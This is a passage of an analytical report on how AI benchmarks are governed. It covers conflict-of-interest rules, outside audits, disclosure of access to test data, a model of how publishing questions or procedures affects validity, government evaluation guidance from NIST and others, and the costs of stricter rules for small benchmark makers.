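Independence can also mean that the owner has no stake in the models. In July 2026, Defense One (2026) described a voluntary testing programme from NIST, the US standards institute that refereed DARPA's early contests. NIST supplies unseen data, the metrics and the scoring, starting with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. Companies can't adjust the test to suit their models, but NIST makes all the main design decisions, so someone else would have to check them.

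An owner who can't find outside assessors can still easily adopt a rule on conflicts of interest. Grand Challenge's *Challenge Timeline*, for a medical contest in 2026, lets members of the organisers' institutes enter but bars them from awards and the leaderboard. It also requires participants to show their real name and affiliation, which makes it harder to collect extra submissions through several accounts. The conflict-of-interest rule prevents organisers from winning, but they could still choose a metric that suits a collaborator at another institute.

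Outside audits have the best record of finding faults. Auditors found wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam and tests in SWE-bench Verified that rejected valid solutions. Arena wrote clearer rules on private testing after researchers examined its data. But audits usually come late and can be expensive. The audit of SWE-bench Verified took at least 828 reviews by engineers. An auditor may also have a commercial interest in the result, as OpenAI and Alibaba did in these cases, so the auditor's method needs as much scrutiny as the task owner's.

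Disclosure doesn't restrict the owner's choices, but it helps readers decide how far to trust them. Readers need to know who had access to the test data as well as who paid for the benchmark. In the FrontierMath case, OpenAI's access to most of the problems and solutions mattered just as much as its funding. The current form for MICCAI proposals covers both, including who has had, or will have, access to the test answers and when. The dates matter because a company that sees the answers after its final submission gains nothing in that round.

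A disclosure takes little effort to write, although a sponsor may object to it. It also depends on the task owner's honesty, since outsiders can rarely tell when the owner has left somebody off the list.

### How much to publish

Auditors want to see a benchmark's questions, but owners want to keep them out of training data. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue that owners should treat test items and procedures differently, because publishing the items lowers a benchmark's validity while publishing the procedures raises it. The procedures include, for instance, who governs the benchmark, how question writers are chosen, how the benchmark is tested for leaks and when old questions are retired.

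They express this in a model of how validity changes from one period to the next:

Bₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ) × Bₜ + A

Here B is validity, δ is the share of validity lost in each period, and A is the validity the owner adds by renewing the test. The loss δ grows as models improve and as the questions become more exposed. The addition A grows with the owner's money, access to experts and accountability.

The model has no estimated values, but invented ones show how it works. Suppose validity starts at 100 and falls by 20% a year if the questions are private or 40% if they are public. Renewal adds 15 points if the procedures are secret or 25 if they are public.

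| Validity after one year | Secret procedures | Public procedures |
|---|---|---|
| Private questions | 95 | 105 |
| Public questions | 75 | 85 |

Esposito and Zhang assume that publishing questions can only increase exposure, that exposure can only increase the loss, and that publishing procedures can only increase accountability. Under these assumptions, keeping questions private and procedures public gives the best result whatever the exact numbers. This conclusion does not come from comparing benchmarks whose owners tried different policies.

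The assumptions leave out the main benefit of publishing questions, that outsiders can find mistakes. In the model, a question's value depends on its difficulty, exposure and weight, so a question with a wrong answer key can count as much as a sound one. If outside corrections added 25 points a year in the example, public questions with public procedures would reach 110 and score higher than the private version. The public audits of Humanity's Last Exam show that this benefit can be large.

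The model also leaves out the risks of publishing procedures. If the school explains exactly how its writers choose questions, a company can produce thousands of similar ones for training. Greater independence could also reduce the money for renewing the test, if the companies that take it are the most likely to fund it.

Esposito and Zhang offer some data from micro1, a company that recruits professionals to train and evaluate AI. Among more than 1,000 professionals, those who did the hardest quarter of tasks earned a pay premium about 28 percentage points higher than those who did the easiest quarter. This supports Esposito and Zhang's claim that people who can write very hard questions are scarce, but it is not evidence about the effects of openness. The claim also serves micro1's commercial interest, since the company supplies such people.

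The advice is still sensible for a test that companies are eager to beat, and MICCAI already follows part of it by publishing designs while organisers keep their test answers private. An owner can recover part of the missing benefit by publishing retired questions and a random sample of current ones that no longer count towards scores, and by letting an outside auditor see the rest in confidence. The auditor should choose the sample, because an owner could pick the questions with the fewest faults.

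### Official guidance

Governments published a good deal of guidance on AI evaluation in 2026, but most of it concerns people who run benchmarks rather than those who make them. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft in January, AI 800-2, with practices for choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. The draft guidance is voluntary and intended mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI systems.

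In July an international network of government institutes, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, completed its first guidance. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced it. The document itself, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), builds on NIST's draft and explicitly excludes advice on building new tests. It asks evaluators to:

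- write down what a benchmark claims to measure and how accurate the claim is
- inspect the questions themselves where they can
- check that the difficulty suits the models, and that there are enough varied questions
- consider whether models could have trained on the test
- compare automatic marking with human judgement on a representative sample.

These duties could still put pressure on task owners. If an owner never explained where the questions came from, an evaluator can't complete the list and might choose another benchmark. The pressure is weak if everybody wants to compare results on the same famous test, even if it is poorly documented.

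The network also warns that choosing to mark answers automatically can lead evaluators to favour abilities that are easy for a machine to score. Task owners are the first to face this choice. The pharmacy school chose answers that models could copy from a leaflet, partly so that it could mark them by exact matching. As a result, it never tested whether a model can recognise when the leaflet has no answer and say so.

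Any binding requirements apply mainly to model developers. The network notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A developer that relies on a community benchmark therefore has a reason to ask its owner for evidence of these qualities, but the code doesn't require the owner to provide it.

NIST came closer to advising task owners in August, when it released another draft, AI 200-2. The American National Standards Institute's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method for organisations that want to build their own evaluations instead of relying on a general test. NIST (2026) took comments until October 6. In November, NIST released a further draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on measuring how much AI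 improves what people can do.

In its report AI 800-3, NIST applied *generalised linear mixed models* to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. These statistical models can separate a language model's ability from the difficulty of individual questions, and in many cases they measured uncertainty more precisely than current methods. Readers can use this approach only if they have results for each question, which gives task owners another reason to release those results.

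In March, EPIC (2026), a US privacy organisation, joined 17 other civil-society groups in asking NIST to make civil-rights principles an explicit requirement of its draft guidance on benchmarks. They also called for tests specific to fields such as housing and lending. Such tests would address a real gap, because a model can do well on a general benchmark and still treat loan applicants unfairly. But the guidance is voluntary, so stricter wording would not by itself oblige task owners to comply.

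### The case against heavier rules

Every check takes time from people who are often volunteers. A university group with one student and a good dataset might manage a design form, but not two independent annotators for every question, a security review, an outside assessor and a statistical report. If all of these were compulsory, the group might not run the benchmark, and large companies would own more of the tests.

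von Laszewski, Brewer and colleagues (2025), in *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry*, give some reason to take this seriously. Drawing on their work with MLCommons and US government programmes, they identify heavy demands on resources, limited access to specialised hardware and a lack of expertise in benchmark design as barriers to wider benchmarking. They recommend training, from undergraduate courses to professional practice, together with open tools and tests that run on smaller computers. Training could improve benchmarks without excluding anyone, but it is slow, and it won't restrain an owner who knows the right method and has a reason to avoid it.

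Delay can also make a benchmark less useful. According to Esposito and Zhang, models passed human performance on the language benchmark SuperGLUE within 18 months of its release. MICCAI's approval process takes about three months from the letter of intent to final acceptance, a sixth of that time. Delay is less of a concern in medical imaging, where a contest may address a clinical problem that will still matter in ten years.

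Common rules may reduce variety too. MICCAI can ask organisers of overlapping proposals to merge them, which saves effort and gives each contest more entrants. However, two separate contests with different metrics might have shown that the winner depended on the metric. A checklist can also reduce variety if reviewers treat unusual designs as mistakes.

There is little evidence yet on how many benchmarks such rules prevent, and nobody counts the benchmarks that people decide not to build. Submissions to the NeurIPS track rose from 1,820 to 1,995 in the year it introduced its hosting requirements, so the rules did not cause a collapse. But submissions had doubled every year until 2024, and the requirements might be one of many reasons for the slower growth.

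People in the field seem to want guidelines even more than quality control. When Maier-Hein and colleagues surveyed 295 people about biomedical contests, 92% said contest design should improve, 87% would welcome guidelines and 71% wanted more quality control. People who were unhappy with contests may have been more likely to answer, which would inflate these figures.

How many checks a benchmark needs could reasonably depend on how people use its results. A student workshop could publish its metric, ranking rule and conflicts of interest on one page, test its scoring program with a perfect entry and keep the scores for each question. A benchmark that helps a hospital choose a diagnostic system, or a government decide whether a model is safe to release, should also have independent annotators and an outside audit. However, small benchmarks sometimes become important without anyone planning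 it. Highleyman considered his handwritten characters a temporary standard, but laboratories kept using them. When that happens, the organisations that rely on the benchmark are usually better able to pay for an audit than the people who made it.
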